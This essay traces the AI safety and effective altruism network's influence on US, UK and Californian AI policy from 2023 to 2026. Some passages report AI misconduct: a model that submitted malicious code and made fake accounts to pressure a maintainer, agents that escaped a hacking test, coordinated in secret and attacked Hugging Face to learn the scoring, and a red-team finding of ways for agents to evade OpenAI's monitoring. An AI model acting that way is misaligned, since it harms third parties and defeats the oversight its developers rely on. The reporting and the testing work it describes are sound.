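Congress was more worried about RAND. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) reported that members of the House science committee wrote to NIST in December 2023 about how outside groups might influence its new work. Lawmakers from both parties wanted more transparency. The network had little to do with NIST's existence or with its being the obvious federal agency to do the testing, but it supplied the person who would decide what to test for.

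### Fellows in the Senate

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held a series of closed meetings on AI in the autumn of 2023, starting on September 13 with the heads of the largest technology companies. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young led the work with him, and Politico found that each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Photographs showed at least two of the fellows at the first meeting. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing regime with Josh Hawley, also had a Horizon fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI.

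Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the institute did not steer fellows toward particular offices. Levine said Open Philanthropy had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, even while it was funding them, and that many of its AI policy grantees did not share its worry about catastrophe. Senator Heinrich's spokesperson said senior staff always supervised his fellow. Senator Young's office said its fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI. Senator Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan.

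None of this establishes who wrote what, because a supervised fellow may still write the first draft that the supervisor approves, as fellows from older programmes routinely do.

The network had other ways to be heard. Senator Mitt Romney said Alstott's testimony in September "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". In December Schumer devoted one of the meetings to doomsday scenarios and invited MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon. He asked the guests for their "p(doom)", the network's slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, had put hers at 15% a month earlier.

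Critics feared this would crowd out other subjects. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who attended the September meeting, thought talk of extinction would lead to rules that did nothing about bias, misinformation or privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the White House's earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said Congress might pay attention to AI only once. Bordelon found that experts with similar doubts were reluctant to speak on the record because Open Philanthropy funded so much of their field.

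But Congress passed no licensing law or general AI safety law. The most prominent recommendation that Schumer's group published in May 2024 was to spend $32 billion a year on research. Knowing a senator's staff and worries was not enough to get a bill through both chambers. This case passes the tests for people and access more easily than any other, but there is no final law whose text can be examined.

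### What else was pushing governments to act

ChatGPT reached about 100 million users within two months of its release, and by the spring governments needed a position on it. China issued rules for generative AI that took effect in August 2023. Its regulators cared mostly about what chatbots might say, a concern they would have had without effective altruists. The European Union had proposed its AI Act in 2021 and was now extending it to general-purpose models. Some government action was almost certain in 2023, and ChatGPT explains the timing better than anything the network did.

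Hinton's departure from Google in May gave officials a famous scientist to quote. The progress of AI seems to have changed his mind more than any advocate did, so his effect on government action should mostly be counted separately from the safety network's. However, he warned about losing control of AI, which drew attention to the same danger the network had been describing.

The public was becoming uneasy as well. The Pew Research Center found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in August 2023, up from 38% the previous December. In March, an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models had made the subject front-page news. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff who oversaw work on the order, said Biden had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is an AI. Public concern and the film could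 have made Biden want to act, but they don't explain why the order included reporting thresholds.

The companies had far more lobbyists than the safety network. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022 (Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). That is more than 20 times what Open Philanthropy set aside for the first Horizon fellows, although the companies also lobbied on taxes, competition and many other issues.

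AI companies didn't agree on what they wanted from the government. Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing in June because it "looks like picking winners". In July seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House to test their models and share information about risks. If industry had written the executive order alone, the order would probably have contained only voluntary commitments. Corporate pressure better explains why the reporting rule was mild than why Biden made reporting compulsory.

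Competition with China had strong support in both parties and was enough on its own to bring about some restrictions on chips. It explains less well why the government required American companies to report their safety tests. Officials could defend the rule as a way to keep track of a strategic technology, and its legal basis was a Korean War law on defence production. But a government interested only in staying ahead of China would have had little reason to ask whether a model might escape human control.

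### Which decisions needed the network

These judgements follow from setting each decision against its rivals. They are estimates, and nobody can rerun the year to check them.

| Decision | Likely outcome without the network |
|---|---|
| Extinction statement | No statement with these signatories |
| A US executive order on AI | Much the same timing and most of the same contents |
| Compulsory reporting above 10^26 operations | Perhaps some reporting; probably not this rule that year |
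| US institute for testing AI | Probably new testing work at NIST, with different leaders and priorities |
| Senate meetings on AI | The same meetings, probably without one on doomsday |
| A British summit on AI | Quite possible, but probably about other subjects |
| Alignment and catastrophe in the Bletchley Declaration | Very unlikely |
| British AI Safety Institute | A smaller body, perhaps concerned with British industry |

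The judgements about Britain are the least certain because they depend heavily on what Sunak was thinking. He might have become alarmed by the extensive newspaper coverage of Hinton that spring. Even then, he would have needed people who could set up a research programme within months. His department had one such person, and almost everyone else he could hire had learned the subject from the network or alongside it.

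The American reporting rule could have come from more sources. The Commerce Department already controlled chips by their performance, so an official with no interest in extinction risk could have thought of using a count of operations to decide which models had to be reported. The lower threshold for biological models is harder to explain that way, because it reflects a specific fear that AI would help someone design a pathogen. Alstott and his colleagues at RAND had spent that year warning officials about that danger.

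## Which gains lasted, 2024–2026

The American reporting rule lasted less than 15 months, ending when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Three days later, he told agencies to review what they had done under the order and undo anything that stood in the way of American dominance in AI.

### Two institutes without the word "safety"

The government institutes proved sturdier. Both outlived the governments that set them up, although neither kept "safety" in its name.

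After Sunak lost the July 2024 general election, the new Labour government kept his institute. In February 2025 it renamed it the AI Security Institute, with more emphasis on crime, cyberattacks and weapons. The institute still tests frontier models. In July 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without the model's cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute reported that no harm resulted. When staff replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often.

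This is the kind of discovery that justified setting up a public testing body. It is also embarrassing for the institute, which had let the model reach the real internet.

The American institute changed more. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that national security had for too long been a pretext for regulation and censorship. He asked the centre to concentrate on demonstrable dangers, such as AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, to assess foreign models, and to resist burdensome rules abroad. The government kept an office that could test models, but Lutnick's instructions barely mentioned losing control of AI, the risk the safety network had most wanted it to study.

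### Early access by executive order

In early June 2026 Trump signed an order asking AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) described the change from his earlier hands-off approach. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argued that the order laid the basis for a workable system but should have been compulsory. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) warned that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking.

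The worry about discretion soon proved justified. Within two weeks the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and OpenAI later limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. By the end of June, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), some people in the industry were longing for regulation like Biden's, whose order had at least specified in advance what companies had to report.

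In mid-October the administration had still not published its framework, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban would be a serious problem for the British institute, which can test a model before release only if the company shares it.

The order resembles the network's proposals. At Bletchley in 2023, several leading companies agreed to let governments test new models, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the American institute access to their models before release. Trump's officials therefore inherited a practice the companies already knew and an office with some experience of it.

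But the order fails the other tests of influence. No public evidence shows that the network's people helped draft it, and senior officials were openly hostile to effective altruism. A government that cared only about hackers and China would also want to see the strongest models first. The order would probably have come anyway, although without the earlier agreements officials would have had to work out the testing from scratch.

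Jeff Alstott's 2023 plan for licensing advanced AI was not adopted. In 2026 the United States had a system that Conner called licensing in all but name, under an administration with no obligations to the network. The system had no published standards that a company or voter could use to check whether officials were refusing models for good reasons.

### California tries twice

Congress had passed no AI safety law by 2024, and the main legislative fight moved to California. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 that February. In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that help write it and lobby for it. The sponsors of SB 1047 were Economic Security Action California, the youth group Encode Justice, and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the extinction statement.

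Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies. It passed both chambers comfortably.

The companies' response to the bill showed how little their leaders had committed them to by signing the extinction statement. Google opposed the bill, as did OpenAI, which argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked Wiener to remove most of the state's power to act before any harm occurred. After he made many of the changes it wanted, the company wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain.

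The opponents had serious arguments as well as commercial interests. Meta gives away the weights of its models, and a developer cannot foresee everything that others will do with a model after downloading and altering it. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and one of the best-known researchers in computer vision, thought the bill would hurt universities and small companies. Governor Newsom could therefore find eminent scientists on either side, and he vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024.

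Newsom then asked Li and two other academics to lead a study of what the state should do instead. In June 2025, they recommended that companies disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents. Wiener wrote much of this into SB 53. Anthropic endorsed it, the rest of the industry fought it less hard than the vetoed bill, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
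|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm; be able to shut the model down | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Companies with the heaviest duties | Those that spend over $100 million training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Those with revenue over $500 million that train a model with more than 10^26 operations |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None required |
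| Reporting a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | A share of the model's training cost, if a violation led to harm | $1 million for each violation |

The experts and advocates had enough influence to put the subject on the agenda, define it in their own terms and win majorities for a strong bill, but not enough to get the bill past a governor when most of the industry objected. The part that survived covers what the most safety-minded companies were largely doing already, although a company now breaks the law if it stops.

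SB 53, the weaker law, did not cover the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI that November, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. SB 53 also faces federal opposition. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Safety frameworks and outside testers

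The frameworks that SB 53 made compulsory began as voluntary policies. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, drawing on ideas from ARC Evals, the testing group now called METR. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. In each policy, the company names abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice produce a biological weapon. It promises to test for them and to add certain protections once a model has or may have them. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its threshold for biological and chemical weapons, so it released the model with stricter filters and tighter security around the model's weights.

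But companies can rewrite their own frameworks. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to halt training on its own whenever its safeguards fell behind, arguing that this would do little good if competitors carried on. The race model of Armstrong and his co-authors gives that argument some support, since one team's precautions reduce the danger only a little if its rival changes nothing. The argument is still awkward for Anthropic, because its founders had hoped that other labs would copy a careful company.

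Outsiders can now check some of what the companies tell the public. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes how two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company. They had unusually deep access and found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring any of its reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began, although a model may try something harmful during this trial-and-error training before anyone has tested it. OpenAI says it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

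Open Philanthropy's field-building seldom produces such a clear result. Redwood was one of its larger grantees in 2022. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 2026 Redwood was running on a $36 million grant from the same donor, by then renamed Coefficient Giving. The money supported people with rare skills, and OpenAI extended its monitoring after letting them test it. OpenAI might have done so anyway after a summer of bad publicity, but someone still had to find the gaps. It admitted the testers voluntarily and has no obligation to do so again.

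### Departures and break-ins

While outside testers were gaining access, many of the safety staff inside OpenAI left. Jan Leike, who led its alignment team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left a month earlier, told Fortune that summer that about half of the roughly 30 people working on long-term safety had gone. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for AGI, left in October, and OpenAI broke up his team.

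Leike and several colleagues went to Anthropic, so the field kept their skills. But OpenAI lost people who might have objected from the inside, and the chance to do so had been a large part of the case for working there. Anthropic also had departures, including Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team there and resigned in February 2026 with a public letter describing how hard it was to let values govern actions.

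In July, agents escaped an OpenAI test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored, a large-scale case of the reward hacking that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had illustrated with a cleaning robot ten years before.

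In October Anthropic admitted that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some of US government agencies, and the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The network had tried hardest to influence these two companies, which have published more about their failures than most companies. A company with no safety staff might have had the same accidents without disclosing them. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that the network made the labs worse, but much stronger evidence that its work has not yet given any lab reliable control over its own agents.

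### Money that depends on the labs

After FTX collapsed in 2022, the field learned not to rely on one volatile fortune, but the next fortune it draws on may be far larger and almost as concentrated. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. If they gave 1% of that to AI safety, the field would receive $1.1 billion, more than three times what Open Philanthropy had given it by 2023.

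Anthropic has also put about 5% of its shares, worth roughly $75 billion, into its own charitable fund, and it matches employees' gifts of stock. Many of its founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, according to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), so AI safety is likely to be among their causes. But many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and nobody knows how much they will give, or to what. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, a projection that also assumes OpenAI will list its shares.

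Money on this scale gives the field an interest in the companies' success. If a treaty or a strict licensing law halved Anthropic's share price by slowing the whole industry, the founders' pledge would lose $56 billion, and some of the groups best able to argue for such a law would see their future income shrink. Stan makes the same point about Redwood and similar groups, whose ability to investigate the labs increasingly depends on what investors think the labs are worth.

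### Who controls Anthropic

In its October filing, Anthropic explained how it would keep shareholders from taking over. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. A company owned by the co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including who fills the remaining board seats. Public shareholders split the other 49.9%, however many shares they buy.

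The special share has no economic value, so the founders can give away their wealth and keep their votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, calculates that they could do this even if they gave away 98% of their stock. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, the share votes in the same proportions as the public. It expires if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the holding company for 90 days.

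Four of the five trustee seats are currently filled, two of them by people with links to institutions that appear earlier in this history. Neil Buddy Shah was a managing director of GiveWell, and Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security. The other two trustees are Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

On paper, this is a stronger defence against investors than OpenAI's board had in 2023, but it does little to counter the kind of pressure from staff and a computing supplier that defeated that board. The founders also hold enough votes to protect their decisions, whether wise or unwise. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press, in a story ABC News ran as *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Other experts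 in the story noted that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure that benefit.

### Too close to restrain the industry?

The day Anthropic's shares began trading, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and that others should take the lead. In *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) objected to the sudden wealth of the company's employees who are effective altruists or sympathetic to them. Jacob Davis argued in the left-wing magazine Jacobin that the movement mostly pays its own members. His article, *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), counted nearly $490 million of Coefficient Giving's $840 million in 2025 grants as spending on long-term and existential risk, overwhelmingly on AI safety. Global health and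 development received about $150 million.

Davis also thought that nobody could call AI safety neglected when a leading safety-minded company was worth $1.5 trillion. But that valuation reflects the profits investors expect from selling AI, not spending on making it safe. His complaint about insularity is harder to dismiss. A small group of specialists will always receive much of the money in a new field, but a donor who belongs to the same circle will find it hard to notice when the work has stopped being useful.

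The movement's defenders can point out that its donors have given up personal gain. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake to a non-profit, and the company's founders have pledged most of theirs. Berger says he does not expect Coefficient Giving to dominate the new philanthropy and sees plenty of room for other organisations. Defenders can also cite the work of grantees such as the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had funded and which helped write a bill that most of the industry opposed, and Redwood, which exposed gaps in OpenAI's monitoring.

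Giving shares to charity removes the personal motive, but a donor with many good causes to fund still wants the shares to be valuable. Neither example tests the hardest case, because the bill was softened at Anthropic's request and Redwood was examining Anthropic's main competitor. A better test would be a grantee that depended on Anthropic money and campaigned to stop Anthropic from training its next model. Until a grantee does that and keeps its funding, the critics' suspicion is reasonable, though unproven.

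### Effective altruism as a political target

In November 2025 Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, blamed American distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires who he said had spent $1 billion on propaganda. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg 2025) explains that Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had traced the funding of hundreds of groups to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans.

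The poll shows a difference between two countries, but not what caused it. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the risks the billionaires discuss. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported nonpartisan work to manage the risks of a technology with enormous benefits. It had also spent years avoiding the publicity that Sacks accused it of buying. Weiss-Blatt had a stronger case when she called the network top-down, which is a fair description of elite persuasion.

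The attacks grew harsher in 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was in a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of its models, accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to make the armed forces submit. His under secretary for research, Emil Michael, called their ideology dangerous. Forlini reported that the department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" in September. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute usually opposes AI regulation but worried about officials singling out companies they disliked. After the June order, he wrote in *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's priority seemed to have become "taking down Anthropic".

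A small network is easy to attack because a hostile official can name its donors, look up their grants and quote a survey in which about 70% of effective altruists lean left. The ties that brought a few of its members close to Biden's White House left them with few allies in the next administration. Gains lasted better when others also had a stake in them. Britain's institute suited a Labour government's interest in security, and Newsom became as closely identified with SB 53 as the safety advocates were.

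Even the network's most valuable converts, Altman and Amodei, could not repair the damage. In September 2026 they gave loud public warnings about AI, and Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown. By contrast, 63% of Americans in a Politico poll that Forlini cites saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

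## What was neglected, and the later turn to public campaigning

Before 2023, hardly anyone in the safety network tried to reach the American public, which now shares some of its fears. The exceptions included Robert Miles, who began explaining alignment on YouTube in 2017, the journalist Kelsey Piper, who began covering it for Vox in 2018, and volunteers who, around 2021, started a website answering common questions.

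In the 2023 online discussion *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?*, a long-time LessWrong reader asked why the community had not done much more in the 2010s to train spokespeople, write for general readers and hire policy advocates, so that plans would be ready when the public took notice. An organiser of the volunteer website replied that the field had many thinkers and few doers. The thinkers had little faith in the wider media, and some discouraged people who wanted to try broad outreach. Even the Center for AI Safety's 2022 contest for short arguments caused a row on LessWrong, because it looked too much like political advocacy.

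### What was left undone

Ordinary legislators heard almost as little as the public did. A participant in the 2023 discussion who had spent about a year and a half in Washington knew 10 to 20 people there whose main concern was AI policy, and had met perhaps 100 others. Most had started before 2022, in ordinary think-tank or government jobs. These jobs bring people close to officials and a few interested offices, but rarely involve visiting hundreds of legislators.

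Advocacy also had almost no money. Open Philanthropy feared that publicity would backfire, and none of its largest AI grants before 2023 paid for a campaign. When Holly Elmore, who had worked on animal welfare, began organising AI protests in 2023, she was raising money for her own salary and very little else. One commenter thought a large donor should have spent up to $1 million (a thirtieth of what Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI) several years earlier on five to ten accessible books about AI and other catastrophic risks.

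Advocates also had no law ready to propose when ChatGPT appeared. Jeff Alstott circulated his licensing plan in April 2023, and the sponsors of California's SB 1047 did not have a bill until February 2024. A researcher at an industry lab admitted expecting the community's demands to grow gradually as more people were persuaded. In hindsight, the researcher thought the community should have had more "huge asks" prepared for the sudden rise in interest.

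The network had few allies among membership organisations such as unions and churches. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, but the publication Transformer found little cohesion among the writers, residents fighting data centres, and researchers worried about superintelligence. In 2026, safety advocates were still urging one another to start going to union meetings and churches. A coalition that began in Pittsburgh that year soon recruited two unions with about 1,000 members each. By then AI was constantly in the news, so the coalition's success does not show that unions would have joined ten years earlier.

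### A community that recruited its own

In a 2024 ethnography of the AI safety community, Ahmed and colleagues explain how the community could grow without the public. They describe an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and discovers the online forums. The student follows career advice from the same circle, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading safety papers that members post on the forums. Forecasts of AI progress and prize competitions draw in others. Members end up in companies, universities and policy organisations, where they pass on what they have learned.

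This was an efficient way to find committed people, and most academic fields do something similar through their journals and conferences. But it mostly found people who already liked long technical arguments. In a 2024 survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts about the community's mistakes, the main complaints, according to Transformer, were that the community argued too theoretically and was too insular. One of the experts, Daniel Filan, said that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, an observer might suspect that something had gone wrong.

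Of the groups the network failed to recruit, the closest to it were researchers on bias, privacy and other present-day harms. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, examines 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics, drawn from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. It reports that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and that 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between the fields. Without the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within one field would have been 90.7%.

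Some separation is normal, and the figure would be easier to interpret alongside the same figure for two other neighbouring specialities. Individuals were also less divided than their collaborations, since 51% of the authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. But Roytburg and Miller's count did not include preprints or forum posts, where much of the safety network's work appeared, so a fuller count might well show a wider gap.

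Campos and Schiff think the network lost useful tools by failing to build a movement. Their example is Henry Spira, an American campaigner for animals with very little money. He talked regularly with employees of companies such as Revlon and McDonald's, but also threatened the companies with embarrassing advertisements and demonstrations until they changed. The safety network had friendly conversations too, but no way to threaten anyone. A movement with many small donors would also have been less vulnerable than the network was to losing any one donor.

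The comparison is a little unfair to the early network, because Spira could show shoppers what Revlon was doing to rabbits, while nobody in 2016 could show Google's customers a comparable harm from superintelligence.

Social Change Lab found in a 2025 report that most advocacy on AI was aimed at insiders. It argued that protest movements might suit AI because the technology changes quickly and affects so many parts of life. The group studies protest, so it was likely to reach that view. Its finding about insiders is more secure than its recommendation, because people inside the field had said much the same.

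### Why the choice made sense at the time

The field had too few people. A former member of Bostrom's institute at Oxford recalled in the 2023 discussion that dozens of subjects there deserved a whole organisation but got about a fifth of one junior person's time. Around 2019, staff saw a decent chance that the quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics would escalate sharply once AI became a mainstream worry. They had practical ideas for preventing this, such as visiting each other's conferences and explaining their concerns in the other side's vocabulary, but nobody had time to carry them out.

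The former staff member still thought the institute had chosen well. Senior people would have had to give up work such as Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risk that some United Nations staff later read. Donors had less of an excuse. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had more money than staff to spend it, and it could have paid journalists, organisers and former legislative aides without taking researchers away from alignment.

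A campaign also needs a problem the public can see. Another commenter noted that for 15 years the average person had cared far more about the economy and health care than about AI, and nothing suggested that this would change as abruptly as it did. Many in the community also expected a small team, or even one clever person in a basement, to build the decisive system with little warning, in which case winning over voters would have achieved nothing. Instead, the most capable systems came from large companies with well-known products, and such companies can be regulated by governments and abandoned by customers.

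The third worry was that simple messages would mislead people. Nobody knew which policies would be needed or which objections would come up, so a media plan might have needed rewriting every couple of years. Publicity could also inspire people to build AI, as Bostrom's book may have done with OpenAI's founders. But they were wealthy technologists, the kind of readers elite persuasion was meant to reach, so their reaction is poor evidence about the risk of talking to voters.

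Some participants saw little to regret. They pointed out that within months of ChatGPT's release, famous scientists and company leaders had endorsed the concern, newspapers were covering it sympathetically, and Britain was funding safety research. They credited this to two decades of groundwork.

### The pause letter and the case for protest

The Future of Life Institute published its open letter on March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio, Russell and Musk. No leading lab paused, and in July Musk announced his own AI company. Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought the letter asked for too little.

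Unlike the institute's 2015 letter, this one demanded an expensive pause from companies and named a deadline. But its detailed policy recommendations came about three weeks later, after the first rush of attention. In a YouGov poll the week after the letter, between 58% and 61% of American adults supported a pause, depending on the wording. The research group Rethink Priorities repeated the poll and found 51% support. Agreeing with a pollster takes no effort, so these figures show that the idea was acceptable but don't show that anyone would vote on it.

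The letter also deepened the quarrel with AI ethics researchers. Timnit Gebru, who had called for slower AI development the year before, was among those who condemned its emphasis on extinction. Campos and Schiff trace some of the resentment to 2020, when Google pushed her out after asking her not to publish a paper on the problems of large language models. When Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, some of her supporters asked why he had not protested her removal.

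Elmore organized street protests for a pause and founded the US branch of PauseAI, a protest group that the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma had started in 2023. In an essay that year, she argued that quiet negotiation works better when others are applying public pressure. In animal welfare, The Humane League negotiates with food companies but also protests against them, and more radical activists break into farms at night to film the conditions. This pressure gives companies a good reason to accept the negotiators' terms. Safety researchers who asked AI companies for access had no such pressure to support their requests.

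She also thought "Pause AI" was a better slogan than "align AI" or "regulate AI", because a legislator who half understood it would be less likely to do something harmful. A pause would require companies to show that a system was safe before building it. Even a slow bureaucratic process could help. American federal agencies take more than three years on average to finish an environmental assessment, and a similar delay would be very valuable if dangerous AI were five years away.

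Elmore named two serious dangers in her plan. The first was partisanship, because if Donald Trump adopted the slogan, she wrote, his opponents might turn against the idea overnight. The second was that a pause might limit computing power while researchers kept improving their methods, so that the first large training run afterwards would produce a sudden jump in ability. She suggested permitting small, scheduled increases in computing power instead of a complete freeze. The second danger looks larger now than it did in 2023, because Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models needed fewer than 10^26 operations, so better methods evidently matter a great deal.

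### MIRI goes public

MIRI had left most public outreach to others since 2013. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, say MIRI began moving toward policy and communications in mid-2023, some months before it announced the change. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. They met Senator Bernie Sanders at their Berkeley offices in February 2026, and Soares spoke at a protest in San Francisco the next month.

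MIRI's governance team wants an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to halt advanced AI development everywhere. Barnett and Scher list about 400 research questions, most of them about governing AI. A treaty would need answers to at least two of them: which computers governments would have to monitor during a halt, and how inspectors could detect cheating. So many open questions in 2025 suggest that the field had done little to prepare for the strictest policy its members might request.

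### Briefing every legislator

ControlAI, the campaign group that Andrea Miotti founded in 2023, took up the work of persuading ordinary legislators. Its *Superintelligent AI* sets out the group's aim of banning the development of superintelligent AI. Its staff ask for a meeting, explain the risk of extinction plainly, and invite the legislator to support a public statement. They hope that enough members of a parliament will eventually force ministers to act, and that some of the legislators they brief will become ministers.

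The best figures come from Canada. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, Ishual (2026) reports briefing more than 135 lawmakers since July 2025, for at least half an hour each. Canada has roughly 430 members of parliament and senators, so one person reached almost a third of them in about 16 months. More than 40 parliamentarians, nearly a tenth of the total, now publicly support the group's statement.

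These results come from a campaigner's own account. Legislators who agree to a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who decline, and signing a statement is much easier than voting against one's party. But the briefings were cheap, and the safety network could have paid for one such campaigner in each of several capitals at any time after 2016. The conversations would have been harder before ChatGPT, though.

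In Britain, the group had briefed more than 140 lawmakers by early 2026. In September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support Labour MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government replied that this was not the right approach. Seventy is about one in twenty members of the two chambers, enough to get a subject debated but far too few to pass a law.

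On September 8, Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that a US bill had the same aim. Legislators in both countries were therefore already at work when public attention suddenly increased that week.

### The crowds of 2026

Late on September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced online that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reported that his post had 24.1 million views within two days, and that researchers at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI followed with their own warnings.

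PauseAI's British branch gained tens of thousands of sign-ups in the following days, as Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, reported. Its director credited Coxon, and the paper also mentioned the news about AI agents hacking companies. Far fewer people attended protests:

| Date | Event | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | PauseAI UK's first protest, at Google DeepMind's London office | 2 |
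| March 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred |
| November 21, 2026 | PauseAI rally for a moratorium | About 1,000 |
| December 5, 2026 | March Against the Machines, London | Hundreds |

The last two figures are from Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026). Growth from two people to 1,000 in three years is fast, but large climate marches have drawn hundreds of thousands. During September's excitement, Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026) raised the question of why worry about AI brought so few Germans onto the streets. Elmore has suggested this is partly because people who understand AI safety tend not to like protesting.

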